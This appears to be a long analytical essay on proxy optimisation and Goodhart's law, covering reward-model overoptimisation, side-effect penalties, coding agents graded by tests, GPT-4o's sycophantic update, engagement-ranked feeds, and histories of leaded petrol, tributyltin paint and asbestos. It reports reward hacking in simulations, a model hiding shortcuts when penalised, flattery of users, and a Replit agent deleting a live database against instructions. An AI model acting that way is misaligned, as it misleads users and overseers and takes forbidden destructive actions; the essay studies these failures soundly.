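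Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with another language model, GPT-4, judging quality. Correcting for the chatbot's tendency to write longer answers did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines the still open question of how much optimisation a given quantity of human comparisons can support.

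### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the pattern outside chatbots, in thousands of small artificial worlds. In some of these, an agent, meaning a program that chooses actions to earn a reward, crosses a grid one square at a time. For each world they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. In 19.3 per cent of experiments, the true reward rose and later fell as the agent optimised the proxy harder. In the rest, optimising the proxy as far as possible gave at least as much true reward as stopping earlier.

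The figure depends on how they built the worlds and blended the rewards, so it does not measure how often real systems go wrong. Their explanation of why the true reward falls is more general. It can be pictured as a walker who wants to go north but follows a faulty compass that points 60 degrees east of north. Each metre she walks takes her half a metre north, so the compass is a useful proxy. Then she meets a wall that runs from north-west to south-east. Sliding along it to the south-east still takes her 0.26 metres in the compass's direction for every metre walked, so she carries on, but each metre now takes her 0.7 metres south. The walls represent the limits on what an agent can do. Optimisation meets more of them as it goes on, and the true reward may begin to fall at each one.

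This suggests that the agent should stop once its progress on the proxy drops below sin θ of the original rate, where θ is the largest angle by which the true direction could differ from the proxy. For an angle of 60 degrees the limit is 0.87, so the walker should stop at the wall. If she knew that her compass was accurate to within 10 degrees, the limit would be 0.17, and she would be right to carry on. In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it stopped the agent so early that on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type of world. The rule also requires someone to know how wrong the proxy might be, which means checking it against the true objective at least some of the time.

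The walker's proxy never falls, but it rises more slowly once she reaches the wall. A slowdown like this would be an unreliable early warning for managers, because progress also slows in healthy projects as the easy improvements run out.

### Tests and penalties for side effects

Other researchers have built games specifically to test for side effects. In one of the *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, an agent has to get past a box to reach its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal quickly, but a hidden score also deducts points for trapping the box. Standard agents learned to take the shortest route.

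SafeLife, by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley (2019), is a larger test based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for tasks such as building or clearing patterns. Changes spread from cell to cell, so one careless move can wreck a distant pattern. The test measures side effects by comparing the final board with the board that would have developed if the agent had done nothing.

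Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a penalty called *attainable utility preservation*. In its simplest form the agent maximises

*R*(action) − λ × |*Q*(action) − *Q*(nothing)|

where *R* is the ordinary reward, *Q* is how well the agent could still pursue some other goal afterwards, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points by a short route on which it smashes a vase, and 9 by a longer one. If smashing the vase changes *Q* by 3 and λ is 1, the short route is worth only 7, so the robot goes the long way round. In 2020 Turner and colleagues tried this in SafeLife with a single other goal that they had generated at random. The agents still completed their tasks and avoided many of the side effects.

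Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's ban on changing unmeasured attributes requires somebody to list them. This penalty has the advantage of not needing a list, but it protects the agent's own options, and other people may care about different things. A robot that reads a private letter can still do everything it could do before, so the penalty would not discourage it. A high λ also discourages large changes that people want. Penalties can even make a problem harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that penalising a model's openly discussed shortcuts at Google made them less visible, but does not show that the model took fewer.

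### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A designer usually chooses a proxy because it correlates with the true objective in ordinary conditions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this correlation to define reward hacking. The definition starts from a *base policy*, an acceptable way of behaving, such as that of a typical human driver. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward while the agent follows the base policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it would be under the base policy.

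In one study's traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is shorter journeys for everybody, and the proxy is average speed. The self-driving cars learned to block the slip roads by stopping on them. Motorway traffic then flowed freely and average speed rose, but the drivers behind the stopped cars waited indefinitely. In the study's other simulations, the proxy left out the political damage from pandemic lockdowns, or put the price of insulin ahead of a diabetic patient's health. The same study also tested a chatbot, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true objective, much as Gao's team had done.

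The table gives the true reward in each simulation, where higher is better. The last column shows the best result with a penalty for departing from the base policy.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy optimised freely | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.3 | −57.4 | −1.2 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −10.2 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 |

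How well the penalty works depends on what it compares. Chatbot developers normally penalise differences in individual actions. In the insulin simulation this achieved nothing, because giving slightly less insulin at each dose differs little from normal treatment but over time takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in the states the agent reaches, in this case blood sugar levels, worked much better. Similarly, someone who checked only how much the farmers in the earlier example pumped each day would have missed the falling water level.

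Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the right strength for one version of their penalty is proportional to √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the agent needs about half as strong a penalty as at 0.5. The table somewhat overstates how well the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best strength for each one, which a designer with only a proxy could not do. The penalties also limit how much an agent can improve. In the pandemic simulation, an agent trained on the true reward scored −2.7, so the best penalised agent achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement.

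In all of these experiments, the researchers had built a separate measure in advance, so as soon as they looked, they found damage that the optimised proxy did not show.

### Code that passes its tests

Coding agents are language models that edit a software project's files and run programs to check their work. Companies often train and grade them on automatic tests, which run the code and compare its output with the correct result. These tests take little effort to run and their results are hard to dispute, but they do not measure maintainability, which is whether a human programmer could understand the code or safely change it a year later. Maintainability matters most in long-lived projects, where each awkward change makes the next one a little harder.

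METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a small trial in its *Research Update* (2025). Its staff gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' own programmers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's work passed the tests in 38 per cent of attempts. The staff then examined 15 of its changes by hand and judged that none was ready to be added to the project.

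| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults of quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the code worked, but little evidence of anything else. The reviewers estimated that a programmer would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a change that had passed, about a third of the time it took to do the job from scratch. The percentages are rough because they are based on only four changes and the two projects have unusually high standards.

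A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had four *maintainers*, the people who decide what goes into a project, review 296 changes that five AI models had written for their projects. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, then a leading test of coding ability. The maintainers also reviewed human changes that their projects had merged years before, without knowing whether a person or a machine had written each change. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes, which shows how much such judgements vary. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would score 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the automatic tests' scores.

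Some of the rejected changes fixed the problem but broke other code in the project. Tests designed to check the fix had missed this side effect. Other changes were rejected only for style or clarity. The agents had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments, so METR does not conclude that they were incapable of better work.

The evidence so far supports the claim that tests overlook maintainability, but neither study shows that training on tests made code less maintainable. Showing that would require comparing two similar models, only one of which had trained on tests. The limited evidence on the trend suggests that maintainability has improved. For example, most of the improvement between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments may have widened by about 10 points a year, but this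 result was weak and shrank when the researchers included only the best models of their time.

### Grading the whole change

The company Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has tried to turn the maintainer's decision into a test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks and grading rules, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some rules are *blockers*, which a change must satisfy to score anything. The graders check that the new code works and run the agent's own tests on the original faulty program, where a useful test should fail. They also limit which files an agent may touch and how many lines it may alter, to catch unrequested changes.

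Tests of what a program does now cannot detect a fault that will cause harm only after the program is changed. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to write a single function that would print all of a program's warnings, so that programmers could later change how warnings work in one place. For warnings of several lines, it used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly. The output was correct, but if somebody later sent warnings to a file instead of the screen, only the first line of each would go there.

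In June 2026 the same model scored best, with 51.8 per cent on all 150 tasks and 13.4 per cent on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more blockers, and gives more weight to thoroughness, such as noticing that a bug also occurs in a similar part of the program that the request did not mention. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 and Grok 4.7 with 28.6. These three had scored 54.6, 53.3 and 47.6 on the previous version, so the stricter standard revealed a gap between the leaders and the rest that the older one had mostly hidden. In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1 per cent for a newer model. These figures are weighted scores, not the share of changes a maintainer would accept, and any change that breaks a blocking rule scores zero.

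A better test is still a proxy. Language models do some of the grading, and an agent trained on similar rules might learn to get higher grades without writing better code. To reduce this risk, Lu and colleagues had each task's author try to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and they keep the tasks private.

Maintainers can notice poor code within minutes of opening it, but the published scores did not reflect what they saw. SWE-bench Verified appeared in August 2024, and METR released its first comparison with human review a year later. People who use coding agents can also misjudge the agents' effect on their work. In another METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. Models have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the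 programmers' mistake is a good reason not to rely on users' impressions alone.

Some side effects are obvious. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to make no changes. He complained publicly, and Replit apologised and added safeguards. Nobody knows yet how much work the less obvious faults will create later, because finding out would require following the same projects for years.

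### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, and sometimes encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that this update added one based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the mistake as focusing too much on short-term feedback.

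Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good. A small group of users had tried the update, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as flattery, and several were more concerned about tone. The company had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had no test for it in its release process. Managers relied on the favourable test results and user data, and released the update despite the testers' concerns.

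Users recognised the problem almost immediately, and many posted examples online. By Sunday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly acknowledged that the model had become too flattering, and that night staff changed its standing instructions to reduce this. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Testers had noticed something before the launch, and OpenAI acknowledged the problem and acted on it within four days of the launch.

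OpenAI does not report that a fall in its ratings revealed the problem. Users and testers noticed the harm even though the main proxy was favorable, which counts against the visibility claim. But this harm was easy to notice because the change was sudden and extreme, and people could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before.

Mild flattery had attracted much less attention. Researchers at Anthropic, led by Mrinank Sharma, had shown in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that several leading chatbots tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. People and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. The general problem was known from separate tests 18 months before the update, but OpenAI did not add such a test to its own release process until the rollback.

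### Ranking social media posts by engagement

Social media companies use machine learning to rank the posts each person sees, usually by predicted *engagement*, meaning the chance that the user will click, reply, share or keep reading. Engagement does not measure whether people are glad they saw a post or how it affects their opinion of others.

In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed Twitter users posts from their ranked feed and posts they would have seen in chronological order, and asked about both. Among political posts, 62 per cent of those from the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the chronological ones, and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38 per cent. Users said the ranked political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer these posts to the chronological ones, though they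 slightly preferred the ranked feed as a whole. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but this may be partly because it showed them fewer posts from the other side.

Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) looked for lasting changes in attitude, rather than how people feel just after reading a post, in an experiment with Meta during the 2020 American election. They moved a random selection of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, although those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, did not measurably change. Critics later pointed out that Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary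 ranked feed may have been less harmful than usual during the study.

Two later experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days before the 2024 election. People who saw less hostility felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The experiment tested only the effect of hostile posts, which are one part of a ranked feed. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement and moved users' views on some issues in a conservative direction, but did not measurably change their hostility to the other party.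 Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on their views.

The last result may help to explain why Guess and colleagues found no change, since their experiment only switched the ranking off. Gauthier and colleagues found that people with the ranked feed started following new political accounts and kept following them afterwards. If an effect persists like this, an experiment that removes the cause for a few months will underestimate it. The studies support a modest version of the damage claim. Ranking by engagement can favour posts that users would rather not see, but its effect on political hostility seems small or absent over a few weeks or months.

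Engagement figures would not have revealed any of this. When George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from a random group of users, those users spent less time on the platforms, so a company that judged the change by engagement would have put the posts back. Outside researchers used separate surveys and experiments to find what harm there was. Guess and colleagues needed Meta's cooperation to obtain their results, and by the time they published them, Facebook had been ranking its feed for more than ten years.

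A company can sometimes find a harm in its own figures if it waits long enough. Showing more advertisements on a search page raises income at once, but people who see too many poor ones gradually learn to ignore them. *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), by Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang, describes how they measured this at Google. They showed different groups of users different numbers of advertisements for months, then showed everyone the same number and compared how often each group clicked. The groups that had seen more clicked less, and Google cut the advertising on its mobile search pages by half. Users' loss of attention had eventually lowered a number the company cared about. But clicks rise and fall for many reasons, and the researchers could identify this one only because they had kept groups of users for comparison.

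## Four harmful technologies, dated step by step

Google could see the effect of its advertisements in its own figures because it counted the clicks of the people who tired of them. With many industrial products, the people harmed are not customers, or they fall ill decades after the sale. Leaded petrol, tributyltin ship paint, asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons all did harm of this kind, and it is well documented who warned of it and when governments acted.

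Four dates matter in each history: when somebody with relevant knowledge first gave a credible warning, when the harm first lowered the promoters' own measure (usually sales or profit), when it first lowered somebody else's measure (such as an oyster farmer's harvest), and when a government took binding action. If the visibility claim is right, people should recognise the harm only after the promoters' own measure has fallen.

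Some of the dates come from case histories in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The agency acknowledges that most of the writers took part in the events and have strong views about them. Their dates are mostly well documented, but other historians dispute some of their judgements about what people should have known at the time.

### Leaded petrol in the 1920s

Knock, in which part of the fuel explodes at the wrong moment, limited the power of early car engines. In December 1921 researchers at General Motors (GM) found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol prevented it. They already knew that alcohol and benzene worked too, but a penny's worth of lead would treat a gallon. *Ethyl*, by the historian William Kovarik (2005), cites a 1923 letter in which Thomas Midgley, who led the research, estimated that leaded petrol could take a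 fifth of the market and earn about $36 million a year.

Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1922, before the new petrol went on sale, scientists at Harvard, Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned GM about it. Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". The US Public Health Service asked whether it might be a "serious menace to public health". Midgley replied that GM had considered the problem very seriously, although it had no experimental data. Sales began in February 1923, and in 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to market the additive.

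The lead additive in petrol first killed the workers who made it. Seven died in Ohio and New Jersey between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924, but outsiders saw no connection between the accidents. Then, in October 1924, five workers from Standard Oil's refinery at Bayway, New Jersey, died within a week. Some of the men poisoned there became so violent that others had to put them in straitjackets. The story made front pages around the world, and New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded petrol.

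These bans came less than two years after the first sale and were the first damage to the promoters' own measure. But they were a response to poisoning by concentrated tetraethyl lead inside a factory. The harm that lasted for decades came from the much smaller amounts of lead in car exhaust, and the companies argued that the refinery deaths were not evidence about those. Midgley told reporters that more than 10,000 filling stations and garages had handled the diluted product for over a year without any reported ill effects. A year was too short to reveal a slow poison. There had also, in fact, been local cases of poisoning where stations mixed the additive into petrol at the pump, as Kovarik notes, and GM moved the mixing to bulk depots in late 1924.

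Over 100 people from industry and public health met in Washington on 20 May 1925 to debate leaded petrol. Frank Howard of Standard Oil described the additive as "a gift from heaven" that the industry could not give up over a possible hazard. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, urged the companies to drop lead and find something else. Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, replied that the alternatives would not work in most ordinary petrol. But company papers show that Midgley had described alcohol and benzene as known remedies for knock in 1922, and that four months after the conference Howard wrote privately that Standard's benzene blend was at least as good as leaded petrol. Benzene is also poisonous, but two dozen other countries already used alcohol blends.

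The Public Health Service then appointed six medical professors to investigate. They reviewed a study of garage and filling-station workers in two Ohio cities, which found some damage to red blood cells but no clear cases of lead poisoning. To estimate the general public's exposure, they relied on a test by Ethyl's own laboratory. About 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine and another 15 per cent in the oil, leaving only 15 per cent to reach the air. But the engine had run for just 1,000 hours. Lead builds up in a new engine only for a while, so an older engine must release a larger share. Independent researchers who measured the air in American streets in the 1960s found far more lead than the committee had estimated.

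In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw "no good grounds" for a ban at that time. It also admitted that the study had covered few people over a short period. It warned that wider use might create very different conditions and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease in susceptible people, and it asked for the investigation to continue.

### Forty years of research by the industry

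The investigation continued, but the industry paid for it. From 1925, Robert Kehoe, medical director of the Ethyl Corporation and a professor at the University of Cincinnati, ran most of the research. Kehoe argued that lead occurs naturally in the body, that the body can get rid of it, and that it does no harm below a certain threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood in adults and 60 in children. In some of his experiments, people ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months or years.

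Kehoe measured the level of lead at which a doctor could see symptoms of poisoning, so his work could not show whether a smaller amount made a child slightly worse at reading. In 1943 Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had previously had lead poisoning. According to Kovarik, industry officials offered Byers research money and threatened to sue him when he refused it. The official limit for children fell from 40 micrograms in 1972 to 10 by the early 1990s.

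A company that cares only about profit can have reason to keep paying for research into the harm it does. The lead industry benefited from research that set a high threshold for harm, because it reassured people more than no research would have. The harm was measured for about 40 years, but not independently of the industry.

Independent evidence came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who was trying to work out the age of the earth from the lead in meteorites. Lead from the air, his clothes and his hair kept contaminating his samples. Once he had learned to keep it out, he realised that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level.

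This mistake could hide a lot of lead exposure. Suppose the natural amount of lead in a person's body is 1 unit, but most people now have 100 and a lead worker has 200. If researchers treat the general population's level as normal, the worker seems to have only twice the normal amount, and nobody else seems to have been exposed.

In 1965 Patterson published a paper arguing that the air of the northern hemisphere held 1,000 times its natural amount of lead, and that people were suffering "severe chronic lead insult". Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and thought it badly wrong, but recommended that the journal print it so that others could demolish it. Both men testified to a Senate committee the following year. Patterson lost research funding over his stand, but samples of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment later confirmed that industry had greatly increased the lead in the environment.

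Patterson had shown that there was lead contamination, but not that it made people ill. Stronger evidence of illness came in the 1970s, when Herbert Needleman and colleagues collected teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren. The more lead the teeth contained, the worse the children did at school, even after the researchers allowed for differences in social background.

### Two American rules in 1973

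The Clean Air Act of December 1970 required a 90 per cent cut in three pollutants from cars: carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. The requirement did not cover lead. Carmakers planned to meet the limits with catalytic converters, which pass the exhaust over a metal such as platinum that speeds up the breakdown of pollutants. Lead ruins the metal. *Gasoline Lead Additive and Cost Effects of Potential 1975-1976 Emission Control Systems* (Hinton, Iura and colleagues, 1973) explained that all the systems then planned for 1975 and 1976 included a converter, so the new cars would need unleaded petrol.

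On 10 January 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered that one grade of unleaded petrol be generally available by July 1974, in order to protect catalytic converters. GM had supported converters as the best way to meet the emission limits, and it had no lead profits to lose because it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962.

The rule to protect people's health came later that year, on 28 November, when the EPA (1973) limited the average lead content of each refinery's petrol to 1.7 grams a gallon by July 1975, 1.2 by July 1976, 0.9 by July 1977 and 0.6 by July 1978. It said many people in cities, particularly children, were getting too much lead from food, water, air, dust and old paint as well as petrol, but petrol was a source it could readily control. It expected the rule to cost less than a tenth of a cent per gallon. The average included unleaded petrol, so a refinery that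 made half its petrol without lead could put 1.2 grams in each gallon of the other half and still meet the final limit.

Ethyl sued, and in late 1974 a panel of judges struck down the health rule. The full appeals court restored it in March 1976, holding that the agency did not have to prove actual harm before acting.

Both rules helped reduce the lead in petrol. About 40 per cent of American petrol was still leaded in 1985. If that petrol had contained 2.2 grams of lead per gallon, the 1973 average according to Kovarik, the switch to unleaded fuel would have cut the average across all petrol by only 60 per cent. The health limits, which had tightened to 0.1 grams per gallon by January 1986, removed most of the rest. The average lead level in young children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996.

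The EPA made the January rule because lead was spoiling the carmakers' results on emissions. Those results were not a proxy for the harm to children, because lead's damage to converters and its poisoning of children were separate side effects of the same additive. If engineers had invented a converter that tolerated lead, the EPA would have had no reason to make the rule, and children would have been breathing just as much lead.

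### Hard to see, or ignored?

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth uses leaded petrol as his example of slow feedback and calls its problems "nonobvious". Kovarik thinks that the danger was obvious from the start and that the companies ignored the warnings because lead was profitable.

Kovarik is right that people foresaw the danger. They warned of it before the first sale, based on what doctors already knew about lead. But "ignored" is too strong a word, because the warnings were considered before they were rejected. Two cities and a state banned sales, and the government held a conference and appointed a committee of university professors. Some of the warnings had also been exaggerated. Yandell Henderson of Yale told reporters that a car with engine trouble on Fifth Avenue could cause poisoning and mania among passers-by. When nothing of the kind happened, the more careful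 warnings became easier to dismiss.

Wentworth's description fits the size of the harm better than its existence. A small loss of intelligence across a population would have been very hard to detect in 1925, but finding it did not have to take 50 years. Needleman's team compared children who had absorbed different amounts of lead, which did not require following anyone for decades. Researchers could probably have done a similar, less precise study well before the 1970s. They could certainly have measured the air in busy streets instead of relying on one engine in Ethyl's laboratory.

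The main failure between 1926 and 1965 was that nobody independent kept looking for harm. None of the lawyers in the 1974 case knew about the 1920s debate.

The case of leaded petrol supports the damage claim, because GM chose among several additives by price and profit, and its choice harmed health more than alcohol would have. The case does not support the visibility claim, because people warned of the danger before the product went on sale, and lead from exhausts did not reduce sales until regulators acted. It partly supports the lateness claim. The pursuit of profit helps to explain why independent research stopped, but a slow poison would have taken years to understand in any case.

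### Tributyltin and the oysters of Arcachon Bay

Barnacles and weeds grow on the hulls of ships and slow them down. A cargo ship with growth on a third of its hull can burn up to 50 per cent more fuel. In the 1970s boat owners began using paints that contained tributyltin (TBT), a tin compound that poisons whatever settles on the hull. The paints worked better than older copper-based ones, and the newest kinds lasted up to five years.

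In 1970 the biologist S. J. M. Blaber reported that female dogwhelks, a kind of sea snail, were growing penises in Plymouth Sound in England. The condition, called *imposex*, was much more common near the harbour than farther away. *Tributyltin (TBT) antifoulants*, by Santillo, Johnston and Langston, reports that another snail, the oyster drill, developed imposex that same year in Arcachon Bay, on the Atlantic coast of France, and almost disappeared from the bay. But nobody yet knew the cause, and oyster farmers regarded the drill as a pest because it eats oysters. Santillo and his co-authors suspect that people would have done little if the drill had been the only species harmed.

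Farmers first noticed deformed oyster shells in 1974, with pockets of jelly between the layers, and some oysters became so thick that they looked like balls. From about 1976, very few larvae survived. Production fell from 10,000 tonnes in 1979 to 3,000 in 1981.

Alzieu, Heral and Dreno describe in *Les peintures marines antisalissures et leur impact sur l'ostréiculture* how French government scientists narrowed down the cause. Larvae died within days in water from the bay but grew normally in clean water. Oysters were still breeding well in nearby areas with fewer pleasure boats. The scientists then put healthy oysters in a marina and in tanks containing plates coated with TBT paint, and kept others in clean tanks and unaffected oyster beds. The jelly pockets appeared at the same time in the marina and in the tanks with painted plates, but not in the clean tanks or unaffected beds.

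They published this experiment in 1981. In January 1982, France restricted the paints on small boats along the Channel and Atlantic coasts, at first for three months and then permanently. Larvae began to survive again that year, and production reached 12,000 tonnes in 1984. Alzieu (2000), in *Environmental impact of TBT*, also credits the rules with helping the oyster beds recover.

The farmers estimated that the crisis had cost them about 880 million francs between 1977 and 1983. The paint sold for boats in the bay was worth about 2 million francs in 1981. Even if the farmers exaggerated their losses tenfold, the harm was several times the value of the paint over the same period. The paint makers and boat owners did not bear this cost, and they would never have detected it by checking whether the hulls were clean, because the hulls stayed clean throughout.

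Britain acted later, and evidence from snails had more influence there. In 1985 the government set a target of at most 20 nanograms of TBT per litre of seawater. (One nanogram per litre is one gram in a million cubic metres of water.) Biologists soon found that 3 to 5 nanograms per litre were enough to sterilise female dogwhelks, and a 1986 survey found imposex in every dogwhelk population examined in south-west England. In May 1987 Britain banned the sale of TBT paint for boats under 25 metres. British oyster growers had suffered too, but the decline of a snail with no commercial value was an important part of the evidence. Santillo and his co-authors may therefore be too pessimistic about what would have happened without the oysters, though the government might have taken longer to act if only snails had been harmed.

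Large ships were exempt at first. The European Environment Agency's *Booster biocide antifoulants* describes the international convention, in force since 2008, that extended the controls to them.

The damage claim fits this case closely, because the same property made the paint effective and killed the oysters. French scientists found that TBT could harm oyster larvae at about a thousandth of the concentration at which copper did. People noticed the harm when a commercial measure fell, but that measure was the oyster farmers', not the paint makers', so the case does not support the visibility claim about an optimiser's own proxy. The lateness claim has some support, since nobody who profited from the paint had a reason to look for harm to oysters. But laboratories in the 1970s could not measure TBT at such low concentrations, which would have caused some delay whatever the paint makers wanted.

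### Asbestos

Asbestos is a group of minerals that can be spun into cloth and do not burn. Manufacturers used it in insulation, brakes and fireproofing. Inhaled fibres scar the lungs, which is called asbestosis, and can cause cancer decades later.

Lucy Deane, one of the first women to work as a factory inspector in Britain, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Under a microscope, its particles looked as jagged as broken glass. She explained that people could miss the danger because every unhealthy trade has a few old survivors who seem to thrive on it. The way to find out was to compare death rates, but she thought this practically impossible with the time and records inspectors had.

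Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* describes several more warnings. In 1899 the London doctor Montague Murray saw a patient who said that nine of the ten people in his workroom had died, most of them at about 30. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories were now taking more care over dust. Nobody checked the patient's account or the claim about dust. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported roughly 50 deaths among asbestos textile workers.

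Insurers became cautious before governments did. *Mortality from Respiratory Diseases in Dusty Trades* (Hoffman, 1918), a US government bulletin quoted by Gee and Greenberg, reported that insurance companies in the United States and Canada were declining to cover asbestos workers because of the "assumed injurious conditions in the industry". An insurer's measure is partly a forecast, so expected illness can lower it before many claims arrive. But refusing cover protected only the insurers, and the workers went on breathing the dust. Later insurers forgot the lesson, and asbestos claims helped bring the Lloyd's market in London close to collapse in the early 1990s.

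In *Too little, too late?* (1998), the historian Peter Bartrip objects that the early warnings look impressive only when later writers collect them in one place. Asbestos took up less than six lines in the 536-page factory report for 1899, and the standard books on occupational disease hardly mentioned it. Fewer than 4,000 people worked in the British industry in 1921. Asbestosis developed slowly, doctors confused it with tuberculosis, and sick workers left the factories before inspectors could see them. A factory department inquiry in 1917 found no new evidence against asbestos.

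Bartrip gives good reasons why busy officials did not act before the 1920s. His argument is less convincing as a defence of the 1917 inquiry, since new evidence was lacking partly because nobody had made the comparison Deane had asked for 19 years earlier.

The British government moved faster once it had medical evidence. William Cooke described the death of a textile worker, Nellie Kershaw, in the *British Medical Journal* in 1924. In February 1928 a case in Glasgow led to an official inquiry, and a year later the Home Secretary acknowledged in Parliament that asbestos dust had killed a woman in Leeds (Hansard, 1929). Merewether and Price's *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* (1930) covered 363 workers, a quarter of whom had asbestosis. The rate was 66 per cent among those with at least 20 years in the industry and zero among those with less than four. The true overall rate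 was probably higher, because the report left out everyone who had become too ill to work.

The rules that followed in 1931 controlled dust in parts of manufacturing but did not protect people who installed or removed asbestos. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969. Meanwhile, evidence of harm grew. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had about ten times the normal rate of lung cancer. He published the result although the company's directors tried to stop him. In 1960 doctors in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All but two of the patients had been near asbestos, and some had merely played on waste dumps as children.

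Mesothelioma takes about 40 years to appear. If a factory's managers reduced its dust in 1931, they could not learn how many mesotheliomas the new level would cause until about 1971. By then they might have reduced the dust again, and they could say that the deaths reflected conditions that no longer existed. Companies used this argument for decades, and nobody could disprove it when they made it.

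Company profits did not reveal the harm. At Turner Brothers, which owned the Rochdale factory, they peaked at almost £9 million in 1965, 67 years after Deane's report. The clearest early sign that asbestos was damaging profits came in 1982, when Johns Manville, the world's largest asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy because of legal claims. Britain tightened its rules two years later, but the immediate cause was a television documentary about a woman dying of mesothelioma, not the industry's profits. Britain's complete ban took effect in 1999. A study for Greenpeace estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims would have been spared.

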